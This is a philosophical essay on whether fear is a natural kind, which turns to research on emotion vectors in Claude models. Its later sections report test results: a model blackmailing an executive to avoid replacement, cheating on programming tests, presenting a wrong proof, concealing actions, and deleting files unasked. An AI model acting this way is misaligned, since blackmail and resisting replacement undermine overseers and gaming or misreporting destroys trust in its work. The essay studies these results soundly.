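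This reply works only if, as with water, most undisputed cases of fear share an underlying feature that explains the signs by which we recognised them. The brain scans and SM's panic count against a shared circuit. A shared causal role is more plausible, but "the state that danger causes and that prepares an animal to avoid harm" is very close to the rough description we started with. It therefore adds little to our understanding of fear, just as defining water by what it does would have taught chemists little about water.

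A single explanation can define fear only if there is also just one candidate for fear's underlying feature. Water meets this condition, but fear's mechanism, the effect it was selected for, and its ancestry are all candidates. Each groups together a different set of animals and supports some predictions that the others don't.

Requiring one shared feature may be too strict. Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, point out that biological species vary more than chemical elements such as gold. There may be no property that every wolf must have, yet biologists can still learn about wolves in general by examining a few. Following the philosopher Richard Boyd, Scarantino and Griffiths treat such a kind as a cluster of properties that usually occur together because something keeps them together. Fear could be a kind like this. A racing heart, narrowed attention,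 an urge to escape and later avoidance of the place tend to occur together, even though any one of them may be missing.

But what keeps the cluster together may depend on which animals are compared. In a single rabbit it is presumably a set of circuits. Across mammals it may be common descent, and across rabbits and octopuses perhaps only a similar need to escape. Each answer extends the cluster to a different range of animals, so choosing between them brings back the disagreement over which explanation defines an emotion.

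A rough description can also group behaviours that don't belong together. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Tinbergen and his wife identified elements of autistic behaviour in normal children, and implied that autism was behavioural in origin, not genetic, and often caused by too much intrusive attention. Twin studies have since found that autism is highly heritable. A shy child and an autistic child may both turn away from a stranger, but this is poor evidence that they do so for the same reason.

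Emotion researchers do not agree even on a rough description of emotion. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* quotes one researcher's reaction to a paper on emotional responses in mice and people, that "scientists still don't agree on how to define an emotion." One laboratory may use "fear" to mean a mouse's freezing, while another uses it to mean what a person reports feeling. The argument that we must identify fear before explaining it depends on everyone having identified the same thing.

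### One name for two minerals

Griffiths compares emotion with jade. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, though people use it as if it named only one, as "diamond" does. Geologists have to explain the origin of each mineral, and predict where they will find more of it, separately. Griffiths thinks that "emotion" also covers several kinds of state, and that the words for some individual emotions, such as "anger", probably do too.

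In one of his examples, a man is waiting outside a nightclub when somebody pokes him sharply in the back. He spins round with a threatening face, his body preparing for violence, then sees that a woman has tripped and is smiling in apology. His anger is quick and automatic, and ends as soon as the situation changes. Moral indignation needs a more complex judgement and can last for months. We could draw a similar contrast between a man who jumps back from a stick that looks like a snake and one who lies awake for a week waiting for a biopsy result. Both are responding to danger, but we may learn little about the second response by studying the first.

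"Fear" can still have a definition. Griffiths points out that we can define vitamins well enough as substances that the body needs but cannot make, or can make only in favourable conditions. But vitamins are chemically diverse, do different jobs, and cause different diseases when they are lacking, so a scientist who set out to discover the nature of vitamins in general would be wasting their time. Likewise, "a response to danger" could be a good definition of fear even if we learn little from it about any particular case.

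People can be afraid even if fear fails as a scientific category. Scarantino and Griffiths distinguish two ways in which such a category can fail. "Phlogiston", which chemists once thought was released in burning, referred to nothing. "Superlunary object", meaning anything beyond the orbit of the moon, refers to many things, but we can't learn about all of them by studying a few. If fear fails, it fails in the second way, because there are many cases of fear but studying a few wouldn't teach us about all of them.

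Several philosophers have tried to show that emotions have more in common than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Louis Charland, Jesse Prinz, and Alexandra Zinck and Albert Newen among those who think that everyday emotion categories are uniform enough to be natural kinds. Charland argued that all emotions share one core process inherited from distant ancestors. Prinz compared basic emotions to shots of hard liquor and complex ones to cocktails, in which the liquor still provides the kick. On his view, the man waiting for his biopsy result would have the same basic fear as the man who jumped, combined with a good deal of thought.

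Griffiths replies that the quick response can occur without the thought and can even contradict it, as when someone with a phobia fears a spider they know is harmless. Prinz's view depends on a different claim, that emotions involving thought never occur without the quick response. Griffiths recognises that this is a separate question, and it seems to be an empirical one. If researchers found the quick response somewhere in every case of lasting worry, the two would be less like jadeite and nephrite, two different minerals both called jade, than Griffiths suggests.

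Scarantino thinks Griffiths has answered these critics, and applies the argument to individual emotions in more detail. He argues that any theory of what anger is will fail to fit some cases of anger, which he calls the problem of scope. When a five-month-old baby is suddenly restrained, its anger fits basic emotion theory. Among the Gururumba of New Guinea, some newly married men go through a "wild pig" episode, a ritualised series of aggressive acts that their neighbours attribute to a spirit's bite. Afterwards the elders reduce the man's social obligations. The psychologist James Averill's account of anger as a temporary social role fits the wild pig episode well, but not the baby, who isn't playing any role. Scarantino says theorists tend to dismiss counterexamples to their own definition and collect counterexamples to their rivals'.

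Scarantino proposes dividing the everyday emotion categories until each part supports reliable predictions. He disagrees with Barrett, who looks for common ingredients such as core affect. In 2009 he argued that core affect is no more a natural kind than fear or anger, and that researchers will have to divide it too.

However, nobody knows how to divide fear into kinds. Mineralogists can tell jadeite from nephrite by composition and crystal structure, but the proposed kinds of emotion keep changing. Griffiths originally separated basic emotions from higher cognitive ones and from "socially sustained pretences", in which people follow a cultural script without realising it. *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, a later blog post by one of his co-authors, drops the division between basic and higher emotions as unhelpful, because some cases of anger or shame may fit one theory and some another.

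Even if Griffiths is right, his comparison with jade doesn't show that an emotion has no single defining explanation. Jadeite and nephrite each have one, since each is defined by what it is made of. "Fear" might similarly cover two states, each defined by its own mechanism. The comparison is a reason to ask what defines each of the things we call fear, but it gives no reason to think that any of them is defined by more than one kind of explanation.

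### Emotion, feeling and survival value

In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, Karlijn van Heijst, Mariska Kret and Annemie Ploeger sorted the two rival theories by Tinbergen's questions. They think basic emotion theory is mainly about evolution and the theory of constructed emotion is mainly about mechanism, but they found that most of the evidence on both sides concerns mechanism.

They also conclude that basic emotion theory explains emotion, while the theory of constructed emotion explains feeling. Following the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, they define emotion as a response that regulates the body and promotes survival when something happens, and feeling as the mind's representation of those bodily changes. If they are correct, Panksepp could be right about the rabbit's emotion, and Barrett could also be right to doubt that the rabbit feels what a frightened person feels.

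Van Heijst and her colleagues cite an experiment in which Ulf Dimberg and others showed people a happy or angry face for 30 milliseconds, then immediately a neutral one. The participants were not aware of the first face, but their facial muscles made matching movements. The body can evidently respond to an emotional signal that the person has not noticed. A small movement of the cheek or brow is not a whole emotion such as fear, though, so the experiment does not show that a whole emotion can occur without a feeling.

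Barrett understandably rejects this division of labour. Her theory covers the regulation of the body and the planning of action as well as feeling, and she thinks the concept of fear helps to produce the fear response, rather than being applied afterwards to a finished bodily response. The proposal reserves the word "emotion" for what basic emotion theorists describe and uses "feeling" for what she describes, so it settles by definition part of what the two sides disagree about.

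The two theories largely agree that emotions help an animal respond well to its situation, but this shared claim about survival value is too general to define a particular emotion. In Barrett's theory, an emotion is useful because all mental events help to regulate the body and guide action, so hunger, pain and remembering where one left the car are useful for the same reason. A definition based on the shared claim would not separate fear from anger, or either of them from hunger. A definition that mentioned escape from predators would separate fear from the other two, but only a basic emotion theorist would expect a distinct state to correspond to it.

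The agreement also rests on very little evidence. Van Heijst and colleagues say that researchers have done few direct experiments on the survival value of emotions, perhaps because the answer seems obvious. They suggest that a convincing test for fear might involve releasing hungry lions into a crowded square. They add that much of the work on basic emotions confuses present value with past value. If the two theories explain different things, their shared answer applies to both emotion and feeling, so it cannot distinguish one from the other. The shared claim about survival value may be part of the rough description researchers use to decide what to study, rather than something they have discovered by studying it.

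### A rat, a crayfish and two men in lifts

People who study fear use the category for different purposes, so three specialists would probably group these four cases differently: a rat that avoids the open arms of a maze, a stressed crayfish that avoids the lit arms of a maze, a man trapped in a burning lift, and a man who panics every time he gets into a safe lift.

| | Pharmacologist: would an anxiety drug reduce the response? | Comparative biologist: did they inherit it from a common ancestor? | Clinician: does it need treatment? |
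|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Yes | Yes, with both men | No |
| Crayfish | Yes, in Fossat's experiment | Unknown, perhaps separate | No |
| Man in a burning lift | Probably | Yes, with the rat | No |
| Man in a safe lift | Probably | Yes, with the rat | Yes |

The pharmacologist groups all four together. The comparative biologist leaves out the crayfish until there is evidence from more species. The clinician separates the two men, although they may share the same circuits and ancestors, because only one of them has a fear that is out of proportion to the danger and keeps interfering with his life.

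All three groupings can be right because a category, such as "domestic pets", is natural only for certain purposes. Griffiths adds that naturalness is also a matter of degree. A category is minimally natural if it lets us predict its members' properties better than chance, and scientists look for categories that do much better than that. We choose the purpose, but not whether a category serves it. If the drug had failed to calm the crayfish, the crayfish would not have belonged in the pharmacologist's group, whatever her interests.

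In *Griffiths, Elimination & Psychopathology*, Murphy and Stich imagine a rabbit-like population that splits into two species, one using its large ears to lose heat and the other using them to hear better. An anatomist would group the two species' ears together, but an ecologist would not.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about which of these groupings is a "natural kind". Griffiths prefers homologies because psychology studies mechanisms. *Categories, life, and thinking* (1981) argues the opposite, that analogous features, not homologous ones, form a natural kind, partly because a species is a single individual rather than a class of similar things. On that view, a list of homologous traits would presumably be more like a family's history than a chemical category. The two sides could agree on every fact about the rat and the crayfish and still disagree about which grouping is a natural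 kind.

Even what counts as water depends a little on one's purpose. To a chemist, heavy water is water with a heavier form of hydrogen, but an animal that drank nothing else would eventually die. Cases where the answer depends on purpose are rare enough to ignore for water, but for fear they include most of the animals whose capacity for it is disputed.

### Four questions about a blush

Researchers can use all four of Tinbergen's questions to study an emotion without choosing one answer as its definition. In *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) introduce a theme issue of a Royal Society journal with one section for each question. They treat the answers as complementary and show how an answer to one question can suggest a hypothesis about another.

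Blushing is one of their examples. If people blush because it alerts them to a threat to their social standing, blushing should be more common when their standing is at risk, and it should involve brain processes concerned with the self. If it also serves to appease others, people should blush more in front of an audience. Another example uses a claim about mechanism to make a prediction about development. If gratitude depends on estimating what one owes in return, children should show it only once they begin to understand reciprocity.

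The method works well here partly because the issue is about expressions. A psychologist and a zoologist can both see a blush or bared teeth, so they can agree on what they are explaining. They have more trouble agreeing on the states behind the expressions. Nikolic and colleagues report that many animal researchers define emotions as evolutionarily conserved states of brain and body that particular kinds of stimulus trigger and that organise behaviour. This definition combines ancestry, mechanism and causal role. Rats and people probably share all three, so it causes no difficulty for them, but the issue also contains a review of emotional states in invertebrates. The reviewers rely on signs such as persistent changes in defensive behaviour and the effects of serotonin and dopamine. As with Fossat's crayfish, those signs are not enough if a state has to be conserved to be an emotion, and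 if it doesn't have to be, the definition should not include ancestry.

The obvious objection to allowing several groupings is that it leaves disputed cases undecided. Murphy and Stich discuss a parallel problem with pain, which Griffiths takes from Daniel Dennett. People expect pain both to feel a certain way and to make a creature avoid harm. These go together in humans but may not in a squid or a computer, and ordinary speakers are then unsure whether to call the state pain. Similarly, someone who asks whether an octopus is afraid may find it unsatisfying to learn only that the answer depends on what they want to know.

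But we can often replace the question with better ones, such as whether the octopus will avoid the place where something attacked it, whether a particular drug will calm it, and whether its ancestors had a similar response. Each of these has an answer, even if nobody has found it yet. If we had all the answers, it would be hard to name a further fact about the animal's behaviour or biology that we would learn by deciding whether to use the word "fear". Murphy and Stich take a similar view of concepts in general. They think it matters little whether a future science keeps our present words, as long as its categories support good explanations.

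This reply works less well for feeling. Someone who wants to know whether it is cruel to keep octopuses in small tanks is asking whether the animals suffer, and no choice of scientific purpose would change the answer. Van Heijst and colleagues mention Gordon Burghardt's 1997 proposal to add a fifth question to Tinbergen's four, about an animal's private experience. They think carefully designed tests can bring us closer to knowing that experience, but that we can never know it exactly because we cannot ask the animal. An octopus may be a borderline case of fear because we haven't decided how to use the word, but whether it suffers is a fact about the animal that we may not know.

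## What language models share with human emotion in mechanism and development

Unlike an octopus, a language model has no nervous system and shares no ancestors with us, even distant ones. But it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who are frightened, angry or in love, so some of what goes on inside it might resemble what goes on inside us. If the resemblance were close enough, the model would have a kind of state that was only hypothetical in the first section, one with the mechanism and development of an animal's emotion but a different ancestry. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model.

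### Finding fear in a list of numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, partly through attention, which draws on the numbers for earlier tokens. The model uses the numbers from the last layer to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The numbers at any layer are the model's internal activity. They roughly correspond to the brain activity that a scan tries to measure in a person, except that researchers can read every number exactly and change it.

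Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. A character in each story had to feel the emotion, but the story could not use the word or a direct synonym. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity for each emotion, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. For fear, the calculation was:

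vector for fear = average activity on stories about fear − average activity on stories about all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short stories about people. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity that appeared in unemotional dialogues. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept of fear. When the model processes a new text, the vector counts as more active the further the model's activity points in that direction.

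We can calculate such an average for any set of stories, so the researchers had to check that their vectors represented something. In one test, a user writes that they have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol), feel great and want help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than at 1,000. The difference appeared only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the words around it. The vector separated a dangerous case from a safe one even though their surface features were nearly identical, which helps with the functionalist's problem of what makes an inner state represent danger.

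The vectors are also arranged much as human emotions are. They differ most in valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and they also differ in arousal, from quiet to agitated. These are the two dimensions of Barrett's core affect. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the model's dimensions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might show the same structure. A system that has learned to predict human writing should represent how the emotions people write about relate to each other, but that representation alone doesn't make the system feel an emotion such as fear.

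### Adding desperation

The researchers used steering to test whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activity and seeing how its output changes. Like injecting crayfish with serotonin, it can show causation, not just correlation. The researchers expressed steering strength relative to the typical size of the model's activity, so at a strength of 0.05 the added vector is 5 per cent of that size.

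In one experiment, the researchers gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, asked which it would prefer, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active while the model processed them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, raising one of two equally preferred activities by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77 per cent of the time, and lowering it by 303 points instead would make the model choose it about 15 per cent of the time.

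The list included activities as bad as helping to defraud elderly people, which may have made pleasantness look more important than it usually is. Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's tests) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers 3,600 mostly everyday tasks. Peiris (2026) reports in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the models' preferences among these tasks correlated more with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with valence (−0.14 to 0.22).

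The best-known result comes from a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, Alex can learn that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Runs in which the model blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Adding "desperate" | 72% |
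| Subtracting "calm" | 66% |
| Subtracting "desperate" | 0% |
| Adding "calm" | 0% |

The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version too often recognised the situation as a test. The figures come from a single scenario, although Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a blackmail rate of 22 per cent across a set of scenarios. The figures are good evidence of what the vectors can do, but they don't reliably indicate how often a released model would blackmail anyone.

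Adding a little of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model then revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was unpleasant.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The share of runs in which it cheated on the tests rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as they went from subtracting "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 to adding it at the same strength. One task required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The model cheated on it while writing calm, methodical text when the researchers added "desperate", and amid outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." when they subtracted "calm".

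### What "functional emotion" means

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves as a person might under the influence of an emotion, and that an internal representation of the emotion concept helps to cause the behaviour. This definition uses "function" in the causal-role sense, since it does not mention what any state was selected for. It also leaves open whether the model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotions" with talking about a laptop's memory. A laptop stores information and retrieves it later, but nobody supposes that it experiences remembering.

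Anthropic's definition of a functional emotion is less demanding than Ralph Adolphs's account of emotion, because it does not require the state to outlast its cause or coordinate several kinds of change. But it is too narrow for general use, because it takes human behaviour as its standard and so would exclude an octopus whose fear was quite unlike ours.

One objection is that the model has only a concept of fear, since a novelist can think hard about a terrified character without wanting to run. The researchers accept that the vectors probably come from learning to predict how characters behave, but they answer that the model acts by producing what one of those characters, the AI assistant, would say and do. If the model has access to an email account, a threatening email it writes can reach a real person, unlike one in a novel. This seems to me a good answer to anyone who thinks the vectors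 don't matter, but it doesn't show that having such a vector active is the same as being afraid.

The theory of constructed emotion makes the objection more precise. A language model seems to be permanently in the position SM was in before she breathed carbon dioxide, with something like the concept of fear but no bodily sensations to go with it. Still, the steering results show that the concept alone can change behaviour substantially.

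Peiris doubts that the vectors represent emotions. Stories about desperate people are also stories about people running out of options, so a vector built from them might represent that situation instead. The model would then cheat because cheating tends to follow such situations in human writing, and desperation would be our label. Peiris cites the model's calm tone while cheating as evidence, since a desperate agent ought to sound desperate. More evidence comes from a run in which Mythos Preview had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell once it settled on a trick, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof.

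The wrong proof is weak evidence because emotions follow how a person evaluates a situation, and evaluations can be mistaken. A student who wrongly thinks he has solved a problem is still satisfied. People can also do desperate things while speaking calmly. And "I am running out of options" is close to how a desperate person would evaluate their situation, so Peiris's two hypotheses are more similar than they look. Evidence that the model did dangerous things while no emotion vector was active would distinguish them. Peiris proposes looking for this in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, which Anthropic had analysed with a different method.

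### The same vectors in other models

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's method to two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Anthropic did not release its code, so they rebuilt the method from its published description. They used the same 171 emotions but only nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5.

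The correlations for arousal were weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. With stories by Gemma, they reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With stories by Apertus, neither model's exceeded about 0.21. Gemma's stories may have contained more signs of agitation. Valence was strongest in fairly early layers of Gemma and then largely faded, whereas in Apertus it was almost absent until halfway through the layers. Even two language models, then, can produce a similar arrangement of emotions through different internal processes.

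Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering and left causal tests to later work, so their results show that other models represent emotions in a similar way, but not that the representations affect behaviour. Other researchers have steered small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion vectors changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) moved a model's activity along a line between joy and anger. Three raters, who did not know which texts were which, all agreed that the tone had shifted in the intended direction. The joyful texts were fluent, but the angry ones were mostly garbled swearing. This is a smaller result than Anthropic's, because it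 shows an effect on tone rather than on choices.

A representation can also contain information that the model hardly uses. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* that eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models were enough to classify posts as positive or negative with about 90 per cent accuracy. But removing those directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones did. Either the models had the same information elsewhere or they did not rely on it much for this task.

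*Do LLMs “Feel”?*, by Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed work on mechanism. They traced the expression of six basic emotions to particular neurons and attention heads, the components that draw on earlier tokens, and joined these into a circuit for each emotion. By adjusting the circuits in a small Llama model, they made it express a chosen emotion more than 99 per cent of the time, with no mention of emotion in the prompt. Ekman and Panksepp hoped to find similar circuits for basic emotions in the brain.

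In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross treat the uniformity of a model's fear vector as evidence against the model having emotions. They cite Lindquist and colleagues' evidence against such uniform signatures in the human brain. In their view, people form each emotion anew from how they evaluate the situation, so a uniform fear vector seems to be a learned meaning rather than fear.

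An average over 1,200 stories is a single vector however much the stories differ, so its existence does not show that the model represents fear in the same way every time. Brain scans may also be too coarse to show a pattern that would be obvious in a model. A fairer comparison would measure how much activity varies from one frightening story to the next, both in the model and in people.

### Whose fear, and for how long

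A rabbit's fear is the rabbit's own state, and it lasts for a while after the fox has gone. Sofroniew and colleagues found neither feature in the language model's emotion vectors.

The model uses the same emotion vectors for every character. They represent the user's emotion while the model processes a frantic message, and the assistant's during the reply. In dialogues where the researchers varied the two speakers' emotions independently, the model had one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other person's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, and the directions were much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". People can also represent other people's fear, but they have fear of their own as well. The researchers found nothing that marked one character's emotions as the model's own, though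 they could not rule out such a marker.

The vectors are also local, tracking whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions and sometimes hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same types, the classifier was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But the passages it responded to most strongly in ordinary documents contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

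Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a language model may not need a lasting state, because attention lets it look up earlier text when that text is relevant. If a story mentions that a woman is calm, the "calm" vector becomes active again when the story later refers to her. In another test, a user wrote that the marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard", then described plans for an anniversary party in the same words each time. Just before the model's reply, the "happy" vector was much more active in the "really good" version.

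This is like a woman who forgets everything within a minute but carries a letter telling her that her brother has died. Each time she reads it, she grieves. For most purposes, including predicting her behaviour, it makes no difference whether she has one long sadness or hundreds of short ones. It matters if someone takes the letter, because her grief would then end. Similarly, a model that has lost the start of a conversation has presumably lost whatever effect that part had, whereas a frightened rabbit carried to a safe field still has stress hormones in its blood.

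Looking things up can nevertheless produce something like a worsening mood. Anthropic reports that when a user repeatedly criticised Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 for a mistake, the model's replies became more distressed with every turn. Later models, including Mythos Preview, tend not to do this. So the escalation probably depended on how Anthropic trained the earlier models, and it is not inevitable given how language models are built.

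### Does anything else change?

I think Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is the stronger one. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions, makes threats easier to remember and changes what someone wants to do. On their view, these changes are part of the emotion and not merely its consequences. Cosmides and Tooby's woman in the dark illustrates this. Sonnet 4.5's vectors change its output, but so does every other feature of a conversation, and the model performs the same fixed series of calculations for each token whichever vector is active. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or consciousness. They would accept that a language model had emotions if its states reorganised its processing in a sustained way, as fear can reorganise a whole crowd.

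Some of what they say is missing may already be there. A shift in motivation should show itself in what an agent chooses, and the steering experiments changed which activities the model preferred, whether it cheated and whether it blackmailed. (Goldenberg and Gross describe the rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent as the result of adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm", but these were separate experiments, and adding "desperate" was enough.)

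Although a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, it can also take more or less time to decide by producing more or less reasoning before it acts. Anthropic studied early versions of Mythos Preview that sometimes did destructive things during programming work, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering with unpleasant emotions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, and pleasant emotions had the opposite effect. Steering therefore changed how readily the model acted, but Peiris points out that a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, worked in the same way, so the effect may not be specific to emotion.

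Researchers don't know whether the vectors change attention or memory. Goldenberg and Gross write that the model shows no narrowing of attention, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not test for it. A change is possible because steering alters activity that partly determines what a layer draws on from earlier tokens. Researchers could give a model a long document, steer it with "afraid", and see whether it draws more on the threatening passages and recalls them better afterwards.

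The steering results also have a weakness that neither side mentions. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers kept the vector switched on throughout, so they supplied the persistence they had not found in the model itself. The results show what a lasting state of desperation would do if the model had one. The evidence from unsteered runs is weaker. In six versions of the blackmail prompt, each run 50 times, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active where blackmail was more common, but something else about those prompts could have increased both.

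*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) draws a distinction that philosophers of emotion could borrow. The experiments so far show that the model uses its representations of emotion, but not that these representations produce the coordinated change in evaluation, attention, memory and readiness to act that is typical of an emotion. Whether they do is an open question for further experiments.

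### A childhood in reverse

A child and a language model both learn about emotions partly from people's words. Adults use the word "scared" in situations involving a dog, a thunderstorm or a first day at school, and the child learns to group these situations. During pretraining, the model learns to predict human text. Frightened characters act differently from calm ones, so a model that represents the difference predicts the text better. Sofroniew and colleagues compare this with the theory of constructed emotion.

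The rest of the comparison is less close. Newborn babies already cry, get hungry and calm down when held. A baby's distress, whether or not it should be called emotion, comes before the words for it and is always the baby's own. A language model starts with the words, which it learns in pretraining from millions of writers, none of whom has a special place. It learns to speak mainly as one character, the assistant, only in post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues write that people are "agents from birth", whereas a language model becomes something like an agent late in its training. This order of development may be why the model uses the same vectors for every character.

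There is also no good reason to think that a model starts out ready to learn some fears and not others, as Cook and Mineka's monkeys did. If human writing had been full of people terrified of flowers, a model would presumably have learned to associate terror with flowers as easily as with snakes. What it learned from real writing reflects our inherited fears only because those fears affected what people wrote.

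Post-training changed the emotion vectors' activity in Sonnet 4.5 less than one might expect. The researchers compared the finished model with the base model, which had only been pretrained, just before each began its reply. The two models' patterns of activity correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and at 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones, such as a lonely user's request for reassurance. Post-training changed the activity in much the same way for both types of question (a correlation of 0.90), so it seems to have shifted the assistant's emotional tone as a whole.

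The change was towards quieter and gloomier emotions. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "sad" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less so. When the researchers asked how each model felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, the base model replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation, and the finished model that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The researchers think the shift may come from training the assistant not to flatter users or be hostile to them.

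Upbringing also changes how a child expresses emotions it could already have, and sometimes teaches the child to hide them, as may have happened to the judo competitors who showed less shame. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that punishing a model for showing negative emotions might teach it to conceal them. When a model cheated with its "desperate" vector active, its text stayed calm, which shows that a vector can affect behaviour without affecting tone. In Mythos Preview, the vectors' activity correlated only modestly with another model's ratings of how emotional the replies seemed, at between 0.18 and 0.46 depending on the emotion.

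Anthropic also trains some traits into its models directly, including emotional security and resilience, whereas people usually develop such traits by reflecting on their experiences. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos Preview, the model's answers repeatedly included this contrast and the concern that traits instilled directly might be less robust. A model's answers about itself are poor evidence, because its training shaped them too.

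In comparing the base and finished models, the researchers used the same vectors for both and assumed that the vectors' meaning had not changed, so they could have missed a change in how the model represents fear. They also compared only two points in time, which is too few to show much about development. A developmental psychologist would want to know whether a model distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant before it distinguishes fear from anger, as Barrett's theory might suggest for children, and whether the vectors affect behaviour as soon as they appear. Researchers could find out by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Nobody seems to have done this for emotion vectors yet. The "developmental trajectories" that Van der Ben and colleagues describe run from the first layer of a finished model to the last. Apertus would suit a checkpoint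 study because its developers have published its training data and code.

Results from newer models suggest that the vectors can be better evidence of the coming reply than of a settled mood. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as conversations ending, and measured the vectors just before each reply. The readings were less sad than when a user was in distress, which had not been true of most earlier models. Phrasing the questions more positively made the vectors more positive while the model processed the question, but the difference had almost disappeared by the time it began to answer. For the later Mythos 5, however, *fable and mythos model welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team was enough to make the readings happier. People also answer differently depending on who asks, but we would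 not usually take a change after one sentence as a change in how satisfied they are with their lives.

### How fine a description still fits

Broadly, Sonnet 4.5 matches human emotion surprisingly well. Something in it evaluates a situation as hopeless or dangerous, and that evaluation changes what it does. A smoke alarm does this too, but it connects one kind of sign with one response. The "desperate" vector became active for an eviction notice, a series of failed tests and a shrinking budget of tokens, and it could promote either cheating or blackmail. Because it links many different causes to many different effects, it is more like a central state than a reflex. Findings about people also carried over at this broad level. You could have predicted the main steering results if you knew that desperate people take extreme measures and calm people tend not to.

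The match becomes doubtful as soon as we describe fear in more detail. If fear has to last beyond its cause, the model has at best a substitute, which works while the earlier text is available. If fear has to belong to one individual, nobody has found anything in the model that makes it so. If it has to reorganise attention and memory, nobody has checked whether anything in the model does this. And if the description includes hormones, a heartbeat, an amygdala or receptors for calming drugs, nothing in the model corresponds to them.

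Development in humans and models is similar only at an even more general level. Both a child and a model learn what fear is partly from people who already know, but the child has something to apply the word to before learning it. As with the woman who was bitten by a dog, this difference matters to what the model has now only if it left some trace. One such trace may be the lack of any emotion specific to the assistant.

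A language model therefore differs from a human in more than ancestry and evolutionary function, so it is not the clean comparison we were looking for. Someone who denies that Sonnet 4.5 can be afraid could cite its lack of a body or a lasting state without mentioning its ancestry.

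## Whether missing ancestry changes how an AI system's states are classified

A language model has no animal ancestors, but perhaps some part of its history can replace phylogeny in classifying its states. Sonnet 4.5 learned from text that people had written, went through further training, and followed several earlier Claude models.

### Tinbergen's questions for machines

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Machine behaviour* (2019), proposed studying AI systems much as ethologists study animals, and adapted all four of Tinbergen's questions to them. An answer about mechanism describes the algorithm and whatever triggers it. A driverless car changes lanes because of its driving policy and what its sensors can detect. An answer about development describes how the machine acquired the behaviour, which may come from a programmer's choices, training data or the machine's own experience. A trading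 program can acquire peculiar behaviour from how the market responds to its trades.

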